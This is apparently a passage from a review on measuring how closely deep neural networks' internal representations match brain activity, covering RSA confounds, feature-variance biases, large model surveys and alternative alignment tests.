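
Model recovery tests whether a score can pick out the correct network from a set of candidates. Researchers can also train networks to differ in a known way, either by using different features for the same task or by performing different tasks on the same images, and then check whether the alignment score changes.

### Different features, same distances

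Suppose one network represents only how shiny objects are and another represents only their shape. If the images show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both networks will place the balloons near the light bulbs and far from the dogs. Their RDMs will match, although the networks respond to different features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. The cause is a confound, a feature that varies together with the one of interest. To raise an RSA score, the confound must also reproduce the distances between categories. Unlike session-level bias, such a confound would raise the score even if the scans were perfect.

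Dujmović and colleagues first showed the effect with points in a plane. One system measures the similarity of two points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. In a made-up set of birds and bicycles, the two categories are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart by both measures, so the two systems' similarity tables are highly correlated. In a set of dogs and aeroplanes, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low. The researchers call this a modulation effect, because the choice of images changes the score while the systems stay the same.

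They then trained copies of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network was trained on the original photographs, and others on versions with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified new photographs perfectly when it was present, but were close to chance without it. The ordinary network did equally well with or without the pixel, so it did not use it.

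In one version, the distances between the ten pixel positions matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network, with a correlation above 0.9. For example, if the ordinary network represented dogs and cats similarly, their pixels were close together. The RSA score between this pixel network and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them. On photographs without the pixel, all the pixel networks had low scores.

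The arrangement of the pixels affected the score, which should not have happened if the pixel networks had learned ordinary representations and differed only in the final classifier. However, the test made a match fairly easy. It used only the five most typical photographs from each category, so the RDMs mainly reflected the distances between ten categories, with little variation within them.

### The same effect with monkey and human data

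The next experiment replaced the ordinary network with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images of objects from eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a small white patch to each image and positioned the patches to match the distances between categories in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patches had as high an RSA score with IT as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the original images. The monkeys never saw the patches, so their neurons could not have been responding to them. The main comparison used only the 28 distances between categories, but the full set of images gave similar results.

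In both experiments, the researchers copied the distances from the system they wanted to match, which wouldn't happen by accident. They therefore ran another test with human IT responses to 92 images of faces, bodies and objects. This time they placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of categories. Pixels for people and animals were close together and far from pixels for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched human IT as well as a network trained on the original images. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

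This makes natural confounds more plausible. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only texture might also reproduce the hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken claims about mechanism are probable, but they say their results can't show whether confounds explain the scores in existing studies. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because the added pixels identified the category perfectly, which natural textures rarely do. A network that relied on those pixels would also fail an ordinary accuracy test.

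### Backgrounds in a linear mapping

Linear mappings can also depend on unintended features. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested this with the same monkey recordings, which are part of the Brain-Score benchmark and were made with images of objects on random backgrounds. They fitted the benchmark's usual mapping from network activations to IT responses, then tested it on 168 pairs of images showing the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds.

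The network received either the image that the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the other image of the pair (the swap condition). Swapping the backgrounds cut the explained variance by more than half in all four networks tested. Much of the score therefore came from the backgrounds, although the benchmark is supposed to measure how well networks model object recognition.

The result also shows that the monkeys' neurons responded to the backgrounds. If they had not, their responses to both images would have been the same, and swapping the images would have made no difference on average. A network that represents backgrounds therefore resembles IT cortex in that respect, but not all of the resemblance is evidence about how either system recognizes objects.

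### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

High-variance directions dominate most alignment scores. This would be less of a problem if the features that mattered most for a network's output also accounted for the most variance. To test whether they do, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features at once, each with its own output.

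In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The hard feature is non-linear, meaning that no weighted sum of the four inputs can give it, because changing any one of them always changes the answer. The network learned to report both features perfectly, even for inputs it had not seen in training.

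Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much variance each feature explained in the last layer before the output. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

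Learning order explained part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A second reason is that there are more ways to compute a non-linear feature than a linear one, and they produce different patterns of activation. For example, suppose two networks receive photographs of two dogs side by side and must report whether exactly one dog faces right. One network has a unit for "at least one faces right" and a unit for "both face right", and subtracts the output of the "both" unit from that of the other. The second network has a unit for "only the left-hand dog faces right" and a unit for "only the right-hand dog faces right", and adds their outputs.

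| Dogs facing right | First network's units | Second network's units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Left-hand only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Right-hand only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks always give the same answer, but the RSA score between them is −1. The first network responds identically to the two photographs in which only one dog faces right, and its responses differ most between the photograph in which neither dog faces right and the one in which both do. The second network responds identically to the "neither" and "both" photographs, and its responses differ most between the two photographs in which only one dog faces right. All the other distances between responses are equal.

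Lampinen and colleagues allowed for such differences by counting all the variance explained by any combination of the four inputs behind the hard feature. With this measure, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first.

Features present in only 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. In networks that reported features one after another, the earlier ones tended to explain more variance. But the hard feature ended up explaining slightly more variance than the easy one when networks were trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

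The vision networks in the study also varied in which feature they represented most strongly. They had to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an artificial image. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly in a late layer. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too had learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the task was different, both types of network favoured colour and texture over shape. Two networks can therefore learn the same features and still have quite different geometries.

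### Why a feature in full use can be nearly invisible

A layer's output depends on its weights as well as the activations it receives. Suppose an easy feature moves the activations 3 units above or below their average along one direction, and a hard feature moves them 1 unit above or below it along another. If the next layer gives the first direction a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, each feature changes that layer's output by 3, but the hard feature accounts for only 10% of the variance in the activations.

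An RDM is computed from a layer's activations, without the next layer's weights. The table compares this network with two others that each represent only one of the features.

| Images that differ in | Squared distance, both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The network with both features would have an RSA score of 0.99 with the easy-only network and 0.11 with the hard-only one, over a large set of images in which the features are unrelated and each has both values equally often. A linear mapping from the easy-only network would explain 90% of the variance in the network with both features. The easy-only network would score very high on both measures, even though it can't do half of the task.

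Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that one of their trained networks used the weak signal. They calculated the average difference between the activations when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. Doing this for the hard feature reversed the network's answers about that feature, and affected its answers about the easy one only when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature also took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy one, as we would expect if the next layer gives the weaker signal more weight.

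They also removed all but the largest principal components from a network's activations. With two components left, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who plotted the first two components would see two neat clusters and could easily conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

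The RSA scores between trained networks were misleading in the same way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on two hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy features from the same inputs. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

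Rescaling each unit to the same variance would probably not solve the problem either, because even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Noise would make the weak signal harder to detect. In the example above, if random noise with a standard deviation of 3 affected both directions, the easy feature would account for half of the variance in its direction, but the hard feature would account for only a tenth of the variance in its own.

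We don't know whether brains favour simple features in this way. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that if they do, a noise ceiling based on how well people match each other could also be misleading. The networks with only easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. In a comparison with brains, a model that couldn't perform the task could therefore reach or exceed the ceiling.

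### Reorganizing the units

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how the units in a layer divide the task of recognizing handwritten digits. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of these digits. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures only the network's errors. For some networks, the researchers added a second term that lowered the loss when units with the same preferred digit responded alike. The units in these clustered networks formed groups that each specialized in one digit, whereas units in ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees.

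There were 20 networks of each type. Accuracy was 98.6% for the ordinary ones and 98.3% for the clustered ones. The first four rows of the table show how similar each type was to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |
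| Overlap of attributions | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant. The fourth measure represents each unit as a point, with units that respond to similar images close together, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points using Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Attributions estimate how much each unit contributes to a particular answer. The lower overlap means that the clustered networks used more separate sets of units for different digits. Units in the clustered networks were also more strongly connected to other units with the same preferred digit.

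The evidence for a difference in robustness is weaker. The clustered networks were significantly less accurate when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the strongest blurs, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. The added term also had some effect on the alignment scores. When the researchers made it five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936.

RSA missed most of the reorganization, which is unsurprising because an RDM leaves out what single units respond to. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that RSA and CKA were not designed to show that two networks share the same circuits. Their experiment adds evidence that training can produce such a difference at almost the same accuracy, and that the networks' attributions and connections change with it. But the added term changed both how sharply the units responded to particular digits and how they were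 connected, so we can't tell which change affected robustness.

Bertram and colleagues also found that a sample of neurons can score high on RSA even when it is missing part of the population's range of responses. They chose two samples of about 100 neurons from recordings of the mouse retina. The sample that covered the full range of responses evenly had an RSA score of 0.89 with the whole population, while a less representative sample, made up of ten tight groups of similar neurons, scored 0.95.

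### Changing only the training labels

A controlled experiment can also show which parts of training are needed for a high score. In Mehta and Bonner's May 2026 study of broad and fine classes, only the labels differed between networks. They created the broad classes by finding the largest principal components of a trained network's activations and splitting the images at the median of each. One split gives two classes, two give four and three give eight. The new networks started from random weights and received only the resulting labels from the trained one.

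The networks differed only in their training labels, so the labels must have caused any consistent differences in the scores. Training on eight classes was enough to match the 1,000-class network's RSA scores with both macaque IT cortex and the human ventral stream. The coarsely trained networks also matched human judgments of object similarity better than every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more images. They did better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the 1,854 object types.

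When Mehta and Bonner based the broad classes on raw pixels, the networks had lower scores with high-level visual cortex than an untrained network did. A high score therefore depended on which distinctions the labels made, though it did not require many.

The labels could have passed on some of what the original network had learned. To check this, Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes from three simple distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network's score with the human ventral stream but scored slightly lower than a network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP.

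An eight-class label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a 1,000-class label. A high RSA score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object. Keeping only the largest principal components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the results of coarse training, so the eight-class network was not just a simplified version of the 1,000-class one. This counts against the explanation that broad categories dominate the geometry of both networks. Mehta and Bonner did not trace how either network reached its answers, so their study can't show whether the layers they compared used different mechanisms.

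### How often this happens in ordinary networks

These experiments provide several examples of networks that score high but compute differently, and even one is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee the same computation. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens in ordinary networks with high scores, because the researchers deliberately built in most of the differences. That would require many normally trained networks whose mechanisms we understood.

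The background test is closer to ordinary practice because it used a standard benchmark and networks with no artificial cue. But it measured how much one feature contributed to the score and did not compare the networks' mechanisms with the brain's. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that confounds probably exist in the image sets of current and past studies, but their evidence comes from simulations.

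Some evidence suggests that the preference for simple features also extends to natural photographs. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which ResNets trained on ImageNet tended to learn simple features earlier and rely on them more, although complex features still contributed to their decisions. Similar geometries could partly reflect these shared simple features. They could also arise because only a few kinds of representation are efficient to compute or easy to learn, in which case similarity would be better evidence of a shared mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

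### How RSA users can respond

Some researchers think RSA is right to ignore how information is distributed over individual neurons. Dujmović and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, who argue that a later brain region can often read out the same information however the neurons divide it up. This is a reasonable reply to the digit experiment if the question is what information is available for readout. It doesn't answer the objection about confounds, which is that two systems can have the same distances even though those distances come from different features of the images.

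A more direct solution is to use better images. If shininess and shape are confounded, researchers can add dull round objects and shiny irregular ones so that the two features predict different distances. They can also build an RDM from a specific hypothesis, such as that brightness determines the distances, and compare it with the brain's RDM. Dujmović and colleagues consider this a good use of RSA. Natural photographs, however, have too many features to separate them all, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Statistical corrections have the same limitation, because researchers can only correct for confounds they have thought of. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a wider range of image sets and running controlled experiments whenever a conclusion depends on a particular feature.

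They also recommend using several measures at once, such as RSA, CKA and linear mapping. This helps only if the measures miss different things. In the digit experiment, RSA, CKA and the Procrustes score all failed to detect the reorganization, so their agreement was not three independent pieces of evidence. Giving every direction in a layer equal weight wouldn't work either, because much of the variation doesn't affect the output. In the network with two features, the output depends on at most two directions.

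Another option is to compare only task-relevant information. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes a measure based on decision variables, the quantities that determine a system's choices. A correlation between decision variables doesn't depend on their scale, so a weakly represented feature could count as much as a strongly represented one. But researchers would still have to choose a task that requires the feature.

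Changing a network's activations can confirm that it uses a particular feature, but can't show that researchers have found all the important ones. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to change using methods, such as regression or principal components, that favour strong signals. A large change to one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause. They recommend first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, under varied conditions. In the network with two features, this would immediately show that the strongly represented feature explains only half of what the network can do.

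## Surveys of many networks against recorded brains

The controlled experiments compared a few networks that researchers had trained for the purpose. In a survey, researchers compare dozens or hundreds of existing networks with the same brain recordings. This shows how much alignment scores vary among ordinary networks, and whether the variation correlates with any feature of their design or training.

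The practice began in 2014, when Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to better predict the firing of neurons in macaque IT cortex. The relation seems to flatten out among deeper, more accurate networks, as Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) note in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. Another 2014 paper, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, used cross-validated ridge regression to predict IT responses from network activations. The researchers also predicted these responses from recordings in V4, an earlier visual area, to compare the networks with real neurons as predictors.

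Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also used RSA with human fMRI in 2014. They found that early network layers matched early visual areas and later layers matched later areas, with correlations above the noise ceiling. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) describe these results in *Limits to visual representational correspondence* and doubt that they are robust. The noise ceiling was only about 0.15 to 0.2 because the recordings were noisy.

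### Two surveys that disagreed

In 2021, two groups surveyed networks trained on ImageNet and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Storrs and colleagues judged all nine of their networks to be good models of human IT cortex, but Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that none of their 14 fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects.

Storrs and colleagues used brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers. The researchers suspected that a network might learn the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, two networks could both detect edges of every orientation, but one might devote most of its units to a single orientation, which would distort the distances between its responses to different pictures.

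To correct for this, they found the 100 largest principal components of each layer's responses to 3,020 other photographs and computed a separate RDM from each component. They then fitted a weight of zero or more to each RDM to bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the brain's RDM. They combined the layers in the same way and tested the result on images and people not used for fitting.

Untrained networks without fitted weights for the components explained 12% of the explainable variance. Training the networks or fitting the weights alone raised the figure to about 20%, and doing both raised it to 48%. Fitting also made the networks harder to tell apart. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than variation among people would explain, but afterward none did. Neither depth nor accuracy at classifying objects predicted which networks scored higher.

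Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared networks with brain activity without fitting weights. In each of three experiments, six to ten people saw blocks of pictures, with each block showing one category, such as cats or chairs. The researchers averaged the responses over each block and compared categories instead of single images. With ordinary photographs, three networks matched early visual areas as well as people matched each other, but none did so in the two higher areas that respond to objects. With artificial objects, none fully matched the early areas, and only one matched a higher area. A recurrent network and a network trained on images with altered textures had the same limitations.

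The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because in Storrs and colleagues' data, every layer of every network was also significantly below the noise ceiling before fitting. Both surveys therefore found that networks trained on ImageNet do not have the geometry of higher visual cortex without fitting. Storrs and colleagues showed that changing the proportions of the features can remove much of the mismatch. Fitting is reasonable for testing whether a network contains the right features, but it hides the failure of ImageNet training to produce the brain's geometry.

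The studies also differed in how hard their noise ceilings were to reach. Three of Storrs and colleagues' fitted networks were statistically indistinguishable from the lower estimate of the ceiling, but that is easier to achieve when recordings are noisy and people's RDMs agree only weakly. The squared correlation at their ceiling was 0.16, or a correlation of 0.4. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam averaged over blocks, which gave them a much higher ceiling than Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had, so a network had to match the brain data more closely to reach it.

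The artificial objects are another difference that fitting may not remove, since Storrs and colleagues did not test any. Their fitting would also be hard to repeat on Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's data. Storrs and colleagues' 62 pictures give 1,891 distances, but Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's eight categories give only 28, too few to determine 100 weights per layer.

### Architecture, objective and training images

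Later surveys included many more kinds of network. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 models with human visual cortex, using over 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,300 RSA comparisons. They looked for pairs or groups of networks that differed in only one property.

Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with text. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many networks scored similarly high although their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible.

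An earlier survey, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021), also found that architecture hardly mattered, but it found clear effects of the training task. Networks trained to categorize images, or trained without labels, did better than those trained on other tasks. This needn't contradict the later result, since two objectives can score equally well even if many others score worse.

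Other studies disagree about which training images are best. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) collected 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories that matter to people. Networks trained on this set, ecoset, were better models of higher visual cortex in humans. However, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that networks trained on ImageNet predicted neurons better than networks of the same two architectures trained on three other collections, one of which had 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. More images are evidently not always better, but one of the other collections paired images with text, so the training objective changed too.

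Architecture may still matter in ways that these comparisons miss. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss a study in which the structure of convolutional networks helped explain their alignment even before training. Storrs and colleagues' results suggest how this advantage could disappear in a survey. Networks that scored higher before training also tended to score higher afterward (correlation 0.49), but this relation disappeared when the researchers fitted weights to the components.

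In work presented at the 2025 Vision Sciences Society meeting, Conwell and Bonner calculated 21 geometric properties for each of more than 1,200 networks and tested which of them predicted the network's score on NSD. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio that earlier work had linked to learning a new category from a few examples. It predicted scores better than effective dimensionality or object-recognition accuracy did. Some properties of a network can therefore be related to its score even when different architectures tie.

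### Why a network scores as it does

A survey directly measures only how well each network predicts particular brain responses to particular images, compared with the other networks. Existing networks usually differ in several respects at once, so a property associated with high scores may not cause them. Matching networks on their other properties helps, but only for properties that researchers know about and can match.

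Models trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested whether the same models also predict activity in macaques, which have no language. Four people and six macaques saw the same 1,000 photographs, which had captions available for the models. The pattern of scores was very similar in both species for vision models, language models and models that combined the two. A language model's ability to predict human brain activity is therefore not good evidence on its own that language shapes human vision.

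The result doesn't rule out an effect of language on human vision, but the models' scores are not good evidence for one. A caption describes the objects in a photograph, and both species probably respond to those objects, so a model could predict the responses from the caption even if the brain and the model represent the objects for different reasons.

A ranking of networks is also specific to the conditions in which the brain activity was recorded. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted the responses of IT neurons less well when monkeys were performing a task than when they were only viewing the images. The drop was larger 170 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Surveys based on passive viewing may therefore overstate how well networks model IT cortex during a task, particularly its later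 responses.

### Comparing the score with other brains

A model's score is easier to judge when we know how similar two real brains are to each other. In 2025, Feather and colleagues turned this comparison into a criterion called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its internal representations resemble a brain's as closely as another brain's do, allowing for normal variation between individuals. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether people could distinguish a machine from a person by its conversation. Researchers using the NeuroAI version still have to choose RSA, a linear mapping or another measure of similarity.

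Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied this test to 47 networks. They used fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. They used 1,000 videos for choosing layers and fitting, and 102 for testing. Each person saw the test videos ten times, in random order over four sessions. The researchers divided visual cortex into 19 regions, including early areas, the ventral stream, and the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain and processes motion and position.

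Some of the networks had learned to label photographs or actions in videos, while others had learned from images without labels or from images paired with text. Another, VGGT, estimates the three-dimensional layout of a scene from one or more views. The 26 networks in the Taskonomy collection shared an architecture and had learned from the same four million indoor scenes, but on different tasks. They scored below all the other networks. This fits Conwell and colleagues' finding about training images, although the unusual tasks may also have contributed to the low scores.

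Networks from the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn from videos by predicting hidden parts, had the highest average scores with both RSA and linear mapping. VGGT and two versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and text, were close behind. To decide which networks were effectively equivalent to the top one in a region, Höfling and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the top network's average score each time. They counted another network as equivalent if its score fell within the range that contained 95% of these averages. Most regions had several equivalent networks.

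This is a loose definition of a tie, because the range reflects only how the top network's score varies from person to person. Two networks could count as tied even if one scored slightly higher in every person. Still, a difference that small would hardly justify calling one network brain-like and the other not.

With linear mapping, the best networks reached or exceeded the similarity between two people's brain activity in almost every region, which leaves little room for improvement on this measure. Höfling and colleagues saw no such saturation with RSA.

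Noise is one reason a network can predict someone's brain activity better than another person's recording does. Suppose two people have the same true response in a voxel, and noise makes up half of the variance in each recording. One person's recording will explain only 25% of the variance in the other's, because both recordings are noisy. A network has no measurement noise, so if it captures 60% of the variance in the true response, it will explain 30% of the variance in either person's recording. It would pass the test despite missing 40% of the variance in the response the two people share.

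Averaging over people gives a stricter reference. In the same example, the average of nine people's recordings would explain 45% of the variance in a tenth person's. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a reference of this kind and found it substantially higher than the one based on pairs. They suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

Only linear mapping was saturated, probably because a regression, unlike RSA, can ignore network features that the brain lacks. Noise doesn't explain the difference, since it affects RSA as well.

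### Relations between brain regions

A network could pass the NeuroAI Turing Test in V1 and still be a poor model of V1. V1's simple features should predict V1 better than they predict regions that respond to whole objects. A network layer that predicts all regions about equally well probably contains a broad mixture of features rather than V1's specifically.

Höfling and colleagues therefore measured each region's alignment pattern, the list of its scores with all 19 regions. For the human patterns, they compared each region in one person, such as V1, with every region in a second person. Because the comparison uses two people, fluctuations shared by areas of a single brain can't produce the pattern. For a network, they took the layer that best matched V1 and compared it with the same regions. They divided all scores by the typical score between two people, then correlated the network's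 pattern with the human one.

A made-up example with four regions shows how two networks can tie in V1 and have very different patterns.

| Compared with | Another person's V1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| V4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Face-responsive region | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Network A's pattern correlates with the human pattern at almost 1, while network B's correlates at −0.81. A survey limited to V1 would rank the networks equally.

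The human patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. Höfling and colleagues compared them with the density of nerve-fibre connections, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people, and found a significant similarity in six regions, including V1, V2 and V3. This similarity to the brain's anatomy makes it less likely that the patterns come from some peculiarity of the video recordings.

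Every network's patterns were less similar to the human patterns than people's were to each other. The networks with the highest scores in a region often did not have the most human-like patterns, and the V-JEPA 2 networks had low pattern similarity in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be tied for the top on both measures, the number of candidates fell sharply in most regions, and most regions no longer had any V-JEPA 2 candidates.

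The main pattern results come from RSA. With linear mapping, the V-JEPA 2 networks matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. Höfling and colleagues argue that a network can be useful for predicting brain responses without being a good model of how the region works, and they take this result as a sign that linear mapping can't distinguish the two.

The pattern test is a stricter test of geometry, but a network that passes it could still compute its responses differently from the brain. A network could also fail the test despite carrying out the same steps as the visual system. If it combined several of those steps in one layer, no single layer would have V1's pattern. Because the test uses a correlation, it ignores the overall level of the scores, so Höfling and colleagues apply it alongside the usual score.

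### When measures disagree

The choice of measure can also change the order of the networks. Höfling and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found inconsistent rankings between measures. Even changing the distance used within RSA can be enough. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* compared AlexNet with a large version of CLIP. CLIP generally scored lower than AlexNet with correlation distance and slightly higher with Euclidean distance. Only Euclidean distance takes response strength into account, so the two rankings are based on slightly different kinds of similarity.

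Two networks can also get the same score on the same measure while predicting different parts of a brain region's responses. Suppose the responses vary equally along two dimensions. One network explains 80% of the variance along the first and 20% along the second, while another explains 50% along each. Both explain half of the total variance.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to detect this. They took the 515 NSD photographs that all eight people saw three times and split the repeated responses into two sets. They predicted one set from the other to find the dimensions of each region's response that reappear reliably. They then predicted the region's responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how fully the predictions covered each dimension.

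In the early and intermediate visual areas studied, three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the reliable structure on average. Other people's brains covered 96% of the most reliable dimension and 87% of the top ten combined, weighted by reliability. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture predicted a region about equally accurately but covered different dimensions. An ordinary survey would have scored the two networks as tied, which might have suggested that training made no difference.

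This happened only in some cases, and the study covered four architectures and no higher visual areas. But it shows that researchers can separate tied networks without adding another overall score, by using information in the existing predictions that is lost in averaging.

### Predicting the network from the brain

All of these surveys measure how well a network predicts the brain. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also measures how well the brain predicts a network, using the macaque IT recordings mentioned earlier. It reports that networks that explained about 50% of the variance in neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from the other's worked equally well in both directions.

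The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, on various backgrounds. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers also used 300 drawings, outlines and other unusual versions of the same objects. Kar concludes that current networks solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use.

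The comparison between monkeys matters because a sample of neurons might predict everything poorly. The recorded neurons could predict another monkey's neurons, so noise and small samples can't fully explain why they failed to predict network units. But electrodes reach only part of IT cortex. If they sampled similar neurons in both monkeys, those neurons would predict each other well, and a network unit that seemed unlike anything in the brain might still resemble neurons that weren't recorded. The asymmetry is good evidence that networks contain much that the recorded neurons don't, but weaker evidence that the whole brain lacks it.

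Which methods look best at separating networks also depends on the direction of the mapping. When Thobani and colleagues compared four networks with mouse recordings, stricter mappings separated the networks more clearly in the usual direction, from network to brain, but less clearly from brain to network. Averaged over both directions, the methods separated the networks about equally well.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether training could reduce the asymmetry. They trained ResNet-50 networks without labels or brain data, and added a penalty that controlled how quickly variance fell across one layer's principal components. If component $i$ has variance proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ concentrates more of the variance in the first few components.

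The variance that macaque IT neurons explained in the network's units rose from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in those with the largest $\alpha$. Kostousov and colleagues combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ into an index that is low if either of them is low:

$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The index rose from about 20% to 31%. The paper describes the loss in forward prediction as modest, but these figures suggest it was considerable. An index of 20% with $R$ at 12% implies a forward score of around 60%, while an index of 31% with $R$ at 29% implies a score of about 33%. The calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, but much of the gain in symmetry seems to come from predicting the brain less well.

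The networks with larger $\alpha$ also had lower effective dimensionality. Their units may have become easier to predict because they were less varied, rather than because they had acquired features that the brain uses. A high reverse score therefore supports a model only if the forward score is also high. For example, a network whose units all responded only to brightness might be very easy to predict from the brain, but it would be a poor model of IT cortex.

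### Convergence and mismatch together

The asymmetry seems to conflict with evidence that networks are becoming alike. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces" (quoted in *MAME*, a study of human and machine perception). If brains have learned from the same reality, they might have arrived at a similar model.

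The best evidence for vision comes from studies of dimensions that many networks share. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Some dimensions appeared in many networks, and these universal dimensions were the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain.

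It is less clear what the shared dimensions represent. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026), they could reflect concepts such as object categories, or simpler properties such as edges and colours, which researchers already knew networks share.

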